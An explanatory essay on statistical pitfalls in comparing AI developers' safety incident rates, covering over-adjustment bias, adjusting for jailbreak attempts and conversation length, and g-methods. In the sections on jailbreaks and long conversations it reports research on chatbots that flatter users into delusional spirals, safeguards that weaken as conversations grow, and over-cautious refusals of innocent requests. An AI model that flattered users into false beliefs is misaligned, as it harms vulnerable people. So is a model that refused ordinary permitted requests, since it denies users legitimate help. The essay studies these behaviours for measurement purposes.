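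The drop doesn't measure over-adjustment bias alone either. The ratio of 2.49 is unadjusted for differences between smokers and other mothers, such as age or income. The researchers also assumed that unmeasured conditions such as malformations and infections affect both birth weight and survival, which would make birth weight a collider as well as a mediator.

Comparing babies of equal birth weight can reverse the result. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts Yerushalmy's older finding that low-weight babies of smokers died less often than low-weight babies of non-smokers, although smokers' babies died more often overall. VanderWeele's explanation, quoted in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, is that a non-smoker's low-weight baby must be small for some other reason, possibly a birth defect, that may be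 much deadlier than smoking.

*Revisiting Overadjustment Bias* (Lu, Cole, Platt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single definition of over-adjustment with four types: adjusting for a mediator, a collider, an instrumental variable or a consequence of the outcome. Birth weight is probably both a mediator and a collider.

An instrumental variable affects which product people use but has no other connection with incidents. If a phone maker installs one developer's chatbot on its phones, the brand of phone might be an instrumental variable. Schisterman and colleagues treated adjusting for such a variable as harmless, apart from its effect on precision. That is true if the analyst has controlled for all the confounders. Otherwise, adjusting for the brand of phone increases the remaining bias, because among people with the same brand, the choice of chatbot depends more heavily on traits the analyst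 didn't measure.

A user's complaint about being harmed is a consequence of the outcome, so an analyst who compares only users who complained, or only users who didn't, has partly selected users by whether they had an incident.

### When adjustment exaggerates a difference

Schisterman and colleagues wrote that adjusting for a mediator typically moves the estimate towards zero, and several later papers repeated this. In *Not always towards the null* (October 2026), Smit, Boroumand and colleagues show that the adjustment can also exaggerate or reverse an effect.

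Adjusting for the mediator replaces the total, d + (a × k), with d. If d and a × k have the same sign, d is closer to zero than the total. If they have opposite signs, they partly cancel in the total, and adjustment removes a × k, which was offsetting d.

Smit and colleagues simulated a study of education and breast cancer among women in Western Europe. In their simulated data, education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking, but raises it by a slightly larger amount through all its other paths. Without adjustment, the risk was 2 percentage points higher for women with more education. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 percentage points.

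The difference between the two figures implies that the path through smoking lowered the risk by about 11 points. The researchers chose these effect strengths to make the problem visible, so the simulation shows that a large exaggeration is possible but not how often one occurs.

Smit and colleagues predict the direction of the bias by comparing the sign of the effect through the mediator with the sign of the combined effect through all other paths. The table applies their rule to invented differences between two developers, measured in extra incidents per 10,000 users.

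| Through the mediator | Through all other paths | Total effect | Estimate after adjusting for the mediator | Result of adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | +5 | +2 | Difference looks too small |
| −2 | +5 | +3 | +5 | Difference looks too large |
| −5 | +2 | −3 | +2 | Ranking reverses |
| +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 | Difference disappears |

The signs of the two arrows determine the sign of the path through the mediator. If a product makes a behaviour more common and that behaviour makes incidents less likely, the product reduces incidents through that path.

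Adjusting for everything in the data can make the difference between two developers look larger than it is. This happens when the adjustment removes a path that works in the other direction. For example, a developer whose product looks much more dangerous after adjustment may have a safeguard that the adjustment has removed from the comparison. Analysts who defend heavy adjustment as cautious sometimes argue that the real difference must be at least as large as the adjusted one, which is false in these cases.

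Reviewers of health research seldom check for over-adjustment. Van Zwieten, Dai, Blyth and colleagues (2024), in *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health*, examined 84 reviews. Reviewers judging the included studies considered confounding as a source of bias in 54% of the reviews and over-adjustment in only 2%.

### A reversed ranking of two AI developers

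Suppose developers X and Y have the same kinds of users, but X designed its product to keep conversations going. Suppose also that longer conversations are riskier and that X's replies are somewhat safer than Y's in conversations of the same length. The figures below are invented.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who have long conversations | 70% | 20% |
| Incidents per 10,000 users with short conversations | 2 | 4 |
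| Incidents per 10,000 users with long conversations | 12 | 14 |
| Incidents per 10,000 users overall | 9 | 6 |

When conversations are equally long, X has 2 fewer incidents per 10,000 users than Y. But X's design moves an extra 50% of all users into long conversations, which add 10 incidents per 10,000 of those users. That adds 5 incidents per 10,000 users overall, so the total effect of using X is −2 + 5 = 3 more incidents per 10,000 users.

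An analyst who adjusts for length will report that X has 2 fewer incidents per 10,000 than Y. This is correct as an estimate of the direct effect, but someone who switched from Y to X because of that estimate would increase their risk by half.

Adjusting for a rough measure of length could make the products look equally safe. The analyst might have only message counts, for example, when the risk depends on hours of use. Adding the direct effect to the proxy formula gives an adjusted difference of −2 + 5/(1 + b²), which is zero when the proxy captures 60% of the variation in the mediator. X still looks more dangerous if the proxy captures less than that, and looks safer if it captures more. The formula assumes continuous, linear relationships, so the 60% threshold is only a guide for real data.

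### What the sign rule assumes

Smit and colleagues assume that the mediator has the same effect whichever exposure a person has. In the example, a long conversation adds 10 incidents per 10,000 users for both developers. Suppose instead that X's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, so that X has 2 fewer incidents than Y per 10,000 users with short conversations but 4 more per 10,000 with long ones. There is then no single direct effect, because the difference between X and Y depends on the mix of conversation lengths. If the analyst applies both developers' rates to Y's mix, X has 0.8 fewer incidents per 10,000 users than Y, but if the analyst uses X's mix, X has 2.2 more.

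Multiplying the signs of the two arrows also requires each arrow to have a consistent sign, at least within each group of people, because averages can mislead. Suppose that X's product adds 10 messages to the conversations of three quarters of users and removes 10 from those of the rest, who are the only users harmed by long conversations. Each message adds 0.4 incidents per 10,000 of these users. On average across all users, X lengthens conversations by 5 messages and each message adds 0.1 incidents per 10,000 users, so the product of the averages is 0.5 more incidents. In fact, X causes 1 fewer incident per 10,000 users, because it shortens the conversations of the users whom long conversations harm.

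The analyst must also know the net direction of all the other paths, which may work in opposite directions. If unmeasured trouble in users' lives both lengthens their conversations and causes incidents, adjusting for length adds collider bias, which can shift the estimate in either direction. When Smit and colleagues added an unmeasured common cause of smoking and cancer to their simulation, they found that adjustment could move the estimate even further from zero.

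### Why odds ratios can mislead

The sign rule applies to risk differences and risk ratios but may fail for odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios.

*On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* defines a measure as collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values within groups. Odds ratios are not collapsible. Suppose a tester sends the same prompts, half mild and half harsh, to both developers' models and counts the unsafe replies.

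| Prompts | Unsafe replies, Y | Unsafe replies, X | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 | 4 |
| Harsh | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |
| All | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 1.86 | 3.45 |

Both models receive the same prompts, so the harshness of the prompts is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Adjusting for harshness leaves the risk difference at 30 points but raises the odds ratio from 3.45 overall to 4 within each group. An analyst who sees the odds ratio rise may wrongly conclude that harshness had made the difference between the models look smaller than it was.

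*Making apples from oranges* explains that this happens even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, and that it also affects hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur. When an analyst adjusts for a real mediator, some of the change in an odds ratio may therefore come from the arithmetic of odds ratios rather than from blocking the path through the mediator.

The problem is usually small for rare incidents. With rates of 9 and 6 incidents per 10,000 users, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are both 1.50 to two decimal places. But tests designed to provoke failures can produce unsafe replies much more often, and for those tests it is better to report risk differences or risk ratios.

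## Should incident rates be adjusted for jailbreak attempts?

A jailbreak attempt is a user's effort to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. An analyst comparing two developers should adjust for the intent users bring to the product, but usually not for the number of attempts they make while using it. Intent is a confounder, but the number of attempts is a mediator because it also depends on the developer's rules about who can use the product, what the model refuses and what happens to people who keep trying.

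The rate of successful attempts has two parts:

successful attempts per conversation = attempts per conversation × success per attempt

Suppose developer A sees 40 jailbreak attempts per 1,000 conversations, developer B sees 10, and 5% of attempts succeed at each. If every success counts as one incident, A has 2 incidents per 1,000 conversations and B has 0.5, so the crude ratio is 4. Adjusting for attempts means comparing only the success rates, which are equal, so the ratio falls to 1. Choosing between the ratios means deciding whether to hold A responsible for all of its extra attempts (4) or none of them (1).

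The ratio of 1 is useful to an engineer who wants to know how well each model resists an attack. Testers can estimate it by running the same attempts on every model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced a public collection of a million chats, describes an early test of this kind. The researchers took the top five attempts against each of ten models, ran all 50 on several models, and found Llama-2 and Claude the safest. But a test that gives every model the same attempts doesn't measure how many attempts each product would receive in ordinary use.

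### Intent that the developer didn't create

The argument for adjusting is that some products attract more people who want to break the rules. A famous chatbot, A, may draw security researchers and bored teenagers who would have behaved the same way with any other chatbot. If these users make all of the extra jailbreak attempts that A receives compared with a less famous chatbot, B, an ordinary person would be no safer switching to B.

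Services differ in the use they attract. *WildChat* (2024) reports higher rates of toxic messages in its collection of ChatGPT conversations than in five other datasets. One of the five, ShareGPT, also consists of ChatGPT conversations, so a difference between developers can't explain the gap between those two. The two collections may have drawn on different users, or people may have avoided sharing their most toxic chats on ShareGPT.

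Some evidence also suggests that users don't react much when safeguards improve. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) tracks toxicity in the WildChat logs over time. The toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to an update, while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. If attempts depended strongly on the model's safeguards, we might expect users' messages to have changed too. But the researchers measured toxic language, so they would have missed users who responded to the stricter model with politely worded attempts.

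### How common attempts are

No major developer seems to publish the number of jailbreak attempts per conversation. The public evidence comes from surveys and chat logs, which measure different things.

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of these, 13.7% said they had tried once to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and another 14.0% said they had tried several times. Their motives were about equally split between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information.

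These figures are shares of people, so someone who tried once in a year counts the same as someone who tried every month. The survey also asked about attempts only if the person had noticed a refusal, and 57.9% said they never had. Of the 351 who had, 231 (about two thirds) had tried to get round one. A chatbot that never refused anything would therefore have no recorded attempts in this survey, however hostile its users were.

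Creo and colleagues automatically scored 2.2 million logged conversations for toxicity. They labelled a conversation an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic, and a successful one if the model's side was toxic too. They found 73,941 unsuccessful and 36,288 successful jailbreaks, together about 5% of the conversations.

I would not read that 5% as an attempt rate, because the labels ignore intent.

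Insults count as jailbreaks, but calm requests for help with a crime don't. About 78,000 of the conversations come from events at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where people may have been trying to break the models.

### Attempts that the developer's rules prevent

Developers treat the number of jailbreak attempts as something they can reduce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes checking users' identity and trustworthiness before giving them access to powerful models, and penalising users who attempt jailbreaks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical developer suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account.

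The success rate per jailbreak attempt does not reflect the benefit of banning users who keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a user who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, while a user banned after three attempts has a 14% chance. The example safety case uses a more suitable measure, the effort a team of testers needs to get harmful help while all the safeguards, including bans, are operating.

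Bans could matter a great deal if a few people make most of the attempts, and some logs suggest that they might. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed conversations whose first message an automatic moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. In one WildChat sample, 20,690 such conversations with GPT-4.1-mini came from 1,017 internet addresses, or about 20 per address. For GPT-4o, 14,966 came from 10,399 addresses, or fewer than 1.5 per address. Blocking an address would therefore have removed far more risky conversations, on average, in the GPT-4.1-mini sample. However, not all of these conversations were jailbreak attempts, and several people can share an address.

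The published figures make it hard to tell how well bans work in practice. The totals of banned Claude accounts include people banned for signing up from unsupported countries or breaking Anthropic's terms of service, so they aren't a count of jailbreakers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, but it doesn't give the number of banned users who came back with new accounts.

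At least one person evaded a ban at OpenAI. In June 2025 the company banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who, DW reported, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had a system for detecting repeat violators but discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say whether either account involved a jailbreak attempt, and one case can't show how often people evade bans.

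### Attempts that refusals provoke

A permissive model may have few recorded jailbreak attempts because users don't need to get round its safeguards. In early January 2026, the Grok chatbot's account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to a researcher's 24-hour count reported in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The coverage describes users asking for the images rather than working to overcome refusals. A log of jailbreak attempts could therefore have missed most of these images. The formula above would also miss most of them, because it leaves out harm from plain requests.

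Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations at each of two developers include the same harmful request, from the same kinds of people. One developer's model grants 15 of the requests and refuses 5, and the other's refuses all 20. If 40% of refused users attempt a jailbreak, the permissive model gets 2 attempts and the strict one gets 8. An analyst who treats attempts as a measure of hostility will conclude that the strict developer's users are much more hostile, and expect it to have more incidents.

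Kireyev estimated how a real refusal affects whether the user sends another message. The method relies on the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant a nearly identical one in another. The study covered 15 models, some of them in two sets of logs, and 13 combinations of model and logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

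An AI judge then sorted the messages from users who continued. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated to jailbreak-style tactics. After the model had complied, only 6.5% used such tactics. The share of messages after a refusal that count as jailbreak attempts is therefore 20% if only escalations count, but 78% if retries count too.

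The gap between 20% and 6.5% doesn't prove that refusals cause jailbreak attempts. Kireyev matched similar prompts when estimating whether users continued, but not when comparing what they wrote next. Models refuse riskier requests more often, and people who make those requests may be more likely to use jailbreak tactics anyway. Looking only at users who continued also introduces collider bias, because both the refusal and the user's determination affect who continues. If refusals drive away casual users, those who remain will be more determined on average, even if the refusals made none of them more determined.

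Adjusting for jailbreak attempts can also make over-cautious models look safer than they are, because some attempts are harmless. One person in Grosse and Ebert's survey wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Suppose a product has 10 attempts at something harmful and one of them causes an incident, a rate of 10% per attempt. If the developer then makes the model refuse many innocent requests, and users respond with 90 harmless jailbreak attempts, the rate drops to 1% even though the product is no safer.

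### Reputation and the choice of model

People may also send risky requests to the models they expect to comply. The LMSYS logs come from a website that offered many models, and in Kireyev's counts both the requests and the refusals varied between models.

| Model | First messages scored as risky | Share of those that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33b | 34% | 8% |
| Llama-13b | 20% | 24% |
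| Koala-13b | 11% | 37% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 10% | 68% |
| Vicuna-13b | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9% | 34% |
| Claude-instant-1 | 9% | 46% |
| Claude-1 | 6% | 49% |

The model that refused least received the largest share of risky first messages. Users wrote these messages before the model had replied, so refusals in the same conversation can't explain the pattern. Users may have learned from earlier chats or from other people which models were permissive. If so, a developer's weak safeguards increase jailbreak attempts by attracting people who want to make them.

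But the table also fits other explanations. People with risky requests might have preferred Vicuna-33b for an unrelated reason, and some models may have received riskier requests than others. The logs contain no dates or user identifiers, so nobody can check whether people moved to Vicuna after another model refused them.

### The ratio that answers for A's own choices

To find out how much of A's extra risk comes from its own choices, the analyst needs to know how many attempts A would see if it had B's users. Suppose the answer is 20 per 1,000 conversations. With 5% succeeding, A would have 1 incident per 1,000 conversations, twice B's 0.5. A's own rules would then account for the increase in attempts from B's 10 to 20, and its more hostile users for the increase from 20 to 40.

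The invented figures below show how an analyst could arrive at 20. They split conversations by whether the user intended to break the rules before encountering the product.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with users who arrived with that intent | 6% | 2% |
| Attempts per 1,000 conversations with those users | 510 | 255 |
| Attempts per 1,000 conversations with other users | 10 | 5 |
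| Attempts per 1,000 conversations overall | 40 | 10 |

Applying A's two attempt rates to B's mix of users gives 0.02 × 510 + 0.98 × 10 = 20. Both kinds of user make twice as many attempts at A as at B. This could be because A doesn't ban anyone, for example, or because its refusals provoke more retries.

The calculation is valid only if the mix of users is measured before either developer has influenced it. Suppose 6% of conversations at each company would come from users with hostile intent if neither company screened its users, but B's identity checks reduce its share to 2%. The two companies then attracted the same mix of users, so there is nothing to adjust for, and A's choices account for the whole ratio of 4. An analyst who adjusted for the mix among admitted users would report a ratio of 2 and give B no credit for its checks.

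### Finding the middle figure

Researchers could measure people's intent before they have used either product. A survey could ask people about their plans and past behaviour before they sign up, although those with bad intentions may not answer honestly. With consent, researchers could instead use records of people's behaviour on an earlier chatbot, but if that chatbot provoked or discouraged jailbreak attempts, the records would reflect its rules as well as the users' intent. No public comparison of developers seems to have used either kind of data.

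Another option is to compare the same people's behaviour on two products. This should be feasible, since at least 256 of the 906 people in Grosse and Ebert's survey must have used both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The comparison removes differences between people that stay the same across products, but not differences between the tasks they bring to each. Someone who takes homework to one chatbot and forbidden requests to another will make the second look as if it provokes jailbreak attempts.

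A change of access rules at one developer can also help to measure the rules' effect on attempts. If A adopted all of B's rules and its attempts fell from 40 to 20 per 1,000 while the same people kept trying to use it, its old rules must have led to twice as many attempts as B's rules. This ratio of 2 for A's own users matches the earlier result because A's rules have the same proportional effect on both kinds of user in the example. The effect may vary more among real users. Kireyev found that a refusal by GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky first messages.

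Real changes usually affect one rule at a time. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* reported on 9 January 2026 that Grok had begun telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate and edit images, which had previously been free with daily limits. An analyst with the logs could compare attempts before and after the change, and use a product whose rules stayed the same to estimate how attempts would have changed without it.

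This would still be an imperfect experiment. CNN (2026) found that the restriction covered only one way of using Grok on X, and that anyone could still edit images with a button on the site or use Grok's separate website for free. The public outcry could also have changed what people asked for. A subscription requirement also changes who uses the feature, so the analyst would have to follow everyone who had used it before, including those who didn't pay. Counting attempts only among subscribers would mix the rule's effect on people's behaviour with its effect on who remained.

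Users can also move elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that Reddit mentions of one "nudification" app dwindled after a change in terms of service in October 2025. The study covered promotion of the apps, so the decline doesn't show that fewer people wanted such images.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) used a stronger design to study the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against intimate images published without consent. It used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other forums that estimates what would have happened without the law. After the law passed, a request board on 4chan averaged about 3,294 more posts than its synthetic control, and 86.1% of sampled posts asked for sexual images of people who hadn't consented. The p-value was 0.1, the lowest possible when ranking one forum against nine others, so the evidence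 for an increase is fairly weak. But if people do move in this way, a developer that tightens its rules may reduce jailbreak attempts on its own product while increasing them on the product used for comparison. The comparison would then exaggerate how many attempts the rules prevented overall.

An analyst who has neither data on users' prior intent nor a suitable change of rules to study can publish the attempt rate and the success rate separately, but can't assume that the true ratio lies between 1 and 4. If A's users were less inclined to attempt jailbreaks than B's, A might see 80 attempts per 1,000 conversations with B's users, and the ratio due to A's own choices would be 8.

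## Should incident rates be adjusted for conversation length?

An analyst who wants the total effect of using one developer's product should usually not adjust for conversation length. Length is partly a mediator, because design choices affect how long people keep talking and models seem to become less reliable as a conversation grows. Length also reflects case mix, because lonely or distressed people may talk longer with any chatbot. Adjusting for length would remove both influences, but the analyst can remove only the case mix by adjusting for users' loneliness or distress on arrival.

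### Do models become less safe as conversations grow?

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

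OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update, which raised the rate of safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company didn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. To work out how much risk length adds, an analyst would also need a comparison of long and short conversations in ordinary use, which these figures don't provide.

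Independent researchers have made more direct comparisons. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers in stages instead of all at once. This reduced the models' accuracy, and their tendency to decline when offered only wrong answers, by up to 30% on average and by 65% in some models. Models that had at first declined to answer later switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to correct ones. Since the questions were the same in both formats, the format must have caused the decline. But the study measured exam answers rather than incidents, and even its staged conversations were short.

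*DelusionEval* (2026) is closer to the harms that worry regulators. It tested models on the chat histories of people who reported "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Several harmful behaviours became more common as the models received more of the earlier conversation. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models with simulated children who kept asking follow-up questions. The quality of replies often fell, even in models that had scored well on single questions.

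Some tests make the conversation harder as well as longer. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a simulated user who moves from mild, odd experiences to psychotic ideas, and concludes that the danger emerges over the whole interaction rather than in individual replies. A model that fails late in such a test may have failed because the user had become more delusional, and might have failed just as badly if the conversation had started with the user in that state.

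### What makes conversations long?

The best evidence that a chatbot's design affects how much people use it comes from a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Participants spent about five minutes a day with it on average, but daily use differed between the assigned groups. Because the assignment was random, the users' personalities are unlikely to explain those differences.

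The trial didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot, so its findings about heavy use are only correlations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the trial together with data from ordinary ChatGPT users. In both, people with very high use reported more signs of dependence. In the trial, people who used the chatbot for longer or were lonelier at the start had worse well-being at the end. Heavy use may have reduced well-being, but people whose well-being was declining may also have used the chatbot more.

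The trial also provides little evidence about very long conversations. Its participants exchanged a little over 300,000 messages in 31,857 conversations, an average of about ten messages per conversation.

Flattery is another possible cause of long conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had a live chat with a flattering model rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher than people who talked to a less flattering one. People may well talk longer to a chatbot they trust, but the experiments didn't measure conversation length.

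*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is an observational study of chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Conversations in which the chatbot used certain tactics were twice as long as those in which it didn't. The researchers suggest that the tactics may lead to excessive use, but they acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

A gap of that size could also arise if the tactics had no effect, because a long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to use them. Suppose half of all conversations have 10 chatbot replies and half have 50, and each reply has a 2% chance of containing a tactic. A tactic then appears in 18% of the short conversations and 64% of the long ones. Conversations that contain a tactic average 41 replies and the others 22, although the tactics haven't lengthened any of them. An analyst could avoid this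 error by comparing conversations that had reached the same point, some with a tactic in the latest reply and some without, and counting how many more messages followed.

Developers can also try to shorten conversations. ChatGPT now suggests taking a break during very long sessions. When OpenAI launched these reminders, eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* quoted the company as saying "less time in the product is a sign it worked." No public trial seems to have measured how much the reminders shorten conversations, or how much chatbots lengthen them by ending replies with a question. A developer could measure either effect by turning that feature off for a random sample of users.

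The MIT and OpenAI trial also shows how adjusting for time can change the meaning of a result. Phang and colleagues report that voice was associated with better emotional well-being than text "when controlling for usage duration". The choice of voice or text may itself have affected duration. Suppose talking longer made people feel worse. If voice led them to talk longer, the adjustment left that harm out of the comparison and made voice look better than it was. If voice shortened use, the adjustment made it look worse than it was. A company deciding whether to offer voice needs the total effect, unadjusted for duration.

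### How dividing by messages adjusts for length

Dividing incidents by the number of messages adjusts for conversation length, even if the analyst doesn't intend it to. Suppose products A and B each have 2 incidents per million messages. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| | Product A | Product B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million messages | 2 | 2 | 1 |
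| Messages per conversation | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 120 | 30 | 4 |
| Conversations per user per week | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million users per week | 600 | 300 | 2 |

A is as safe as B, four times as dangerous or twice as dangerous, depending on the denominator. The rate per message measures how likely an average exchange is to go wrong, which is useful to an engineer. The rate per conversation measures the risk a person takes by starting one. The weekly rate per user is the closest to what a parent or regulator needs, because it includes the effects of a product's design on both the length and the number of conversations. It still needs to be adjusted for differences between the users that existed before they started using the products.

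Another weakness of the rate per conversation is that the developer decides where one conversation ends and the next begins. If A's app started a new conversation after every 15 messages, its rate would fall from 120 to 30 per million even if nobody's experience changed. The weekly rate per user would stay the same.

Equal rates per message don't show that the models are equally safe at the same stage of a conversation either. A's 120 incidents per million conversations might consist of 15 in the first 15 messages and 105 in the remaining 45. A would then have half as many incidents as B over the length of a typical conversation with B, and its total would be higher because its users continue into the later, riskier messages.

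The choice of denominator already affects published figures. OpenAI estimated rates for both weekly users and messages, with 0.03% of messages showing signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. Attachment is three times as common as psychosis or mania if we count messages, but only about twice as common if we count users. The company rounded these figures heavily, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but we can't rank developers by comparing a percentage of users with a percentage of messages.

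A long conversation also gives an automatic classifier more chances to make a mistake. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation from the trial as showing an emotional cue if any one message did, and warned that this could produce false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless message in 1,000, it will flag 1.5% of harmless conversations with 15 messages and 5.8% of those with 60. A's rate per conversation would then be too high for a reason unrelated to safety. To correct this, people can check a sample of the flags and subtract the estimated share that are false. Dividing by the number of messages instead would stop the errors from rising with length, but it would also remove from the comparison any real harm that came from keeping people talking.

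### The objection that longer use brings more benefit

A's developer could reply that its conversations are four times as long because they are more useful, and that counting incidents per conversation unfairly makes its product look less safe. This objection is reasonable if the number of messages reflects the amount of useful work done. If a typical conversation solves four problems at A and one at B, both products have 30 incidents per million problems solved.

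But the number of messages is a poor measure of benefit. If A and B have the same incident rate per message, but A takes 60 messages to solve a problem that B solves in 15, A's users face four times the risk for the same result. OpenAI made the same point from the developer's side in its remark about time in the product. An analyst who wants to account for benefit therefore has to measure it directly, for example by asking users whether they got what they came for.

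Companionship is harder to assess because the conversation itself may be the benefit. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues were on average less lonely after four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how lonely they would have been without one. Even with good data on benefits, reporting the benefits next to the incident rate seems better than combining the two into a ratio. Drug trial reports similarly list side effects per patient, and doctors and patients weigh them against the benefits.

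### When each reply changes the next message

Sometimes an analyst has a good reason to hold length fixed. For example, a regulator considering a limit on conversation length might want to know how two products would compare if both stopped after 20 messages. Ordinary regression can't reliably answer this, because what the chatbot writes affects the user's state, which affects both how long the conversation lasts and whether it ends in harm.

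*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a simulation to show how strong this feedback can be. A simulated user starts out giving a claim a 50% probability and updates that belief rationally over 100 rounds of conversation. The more often the chatbot flatters the user's current opinion, the more often the user ends up in a delusional spiral. The user's next message reflects the belief that the last reply strengthened, and the chatbot then flatters that stronger belief.

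An example with invented figures shows why regression fails. Products A and B have the same kinds of users, but their chatbots reply differently, so after 20 messages 40% of A's users are distressed and 20% of B's are. At both products, 80% of distressed users and 20% of calm users continue past that point. Among those who stop, 1 in 10,000 calm users and 10 in 10,000 distressed users come to harm. Continuing doubles both risks. The table gives three estimates of how the products would compare if every conversation ended after 20 messages.

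| Method | Incidents per 10,000 at A | Incidents per 10,000 at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only conversations that stopped at 20 messages | 2.29 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| Also compare only users in the same state | 1 if calm, 10 if distressed | 1 if calm, 10 if distressed | 0 |
| Count everyone, as if all had stopped | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Only the last row is correct. The first method ignores the user's distress and underestimates the difference, because most distressed users continued their conversations, so the short conversations contain few of the people A had upset. The second method is wrong because adding distress to the regression holds fixed the distress that A caused.

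G-methods, which the epidemiologist James Robins began developing in the 1980s, are meant for factors like this, which both respond to earlier exposure and affect later exposure. One of them, the g-formula, works through the conversation in order. It takes the share of users that each product has made distressed by message 20, then assigns every user, distressed or not, the risk seen among users in the same state who stopped. This gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 incidents per 10,000 for A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 for B.

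Inverse probability weighting, another g-method, gives some conversations more weight than others. Only one distressed user in five stops at message 20, so each one who stops counts as five. Four calm users in five stop, so each of them counts as 1.25. Among 10,000 conversations at A, the 800 distressed users who stopped count as 4,000 and the 4,800 calm ones count as 6,000, which restores the mix that A had at message 20. The risk in this weighted group is again 4.6 per 10,000.

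These methods depend on assumptions that chat logs may not satisfy. The analyst must know the user's state just before each decision to stop or continue. If bad news that the user never mentions both keeps them talking and puts them in danger, the estimate will still be wrong. Enough people in each state must also stop. If only 1% of distressed users stopped, each would have to represent 100, and a single unusual case could largely determine the result.

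The estimate also treats people cut off by a length limit the same as people who chose to stop. A distressed user who is cut off might feel abandoned, or might open another conversation. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations, because some risks become clear only across several of them. A study of a length limit would have to follow people across conversations for the same reason.

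Estimating the total effect of choosing A over B doesn't require g-methods. In the example, A has 7.92 incidents per 10,000 conversations overall and B has 4.56. The two products' users were alike to begin with, so the difference of 3.36 is the total effect.

### Tests that replay old conversations

Replay tests, such as OpenAI's pre-release simulations, avoid some of these difficulties because every model continues the same saved conversations. *DelusionEval*, another replay test, uses 677 test histories built from 18 people's transcripts to check whether each model's replies show any of 16 behaviours linked to delusional spirals.

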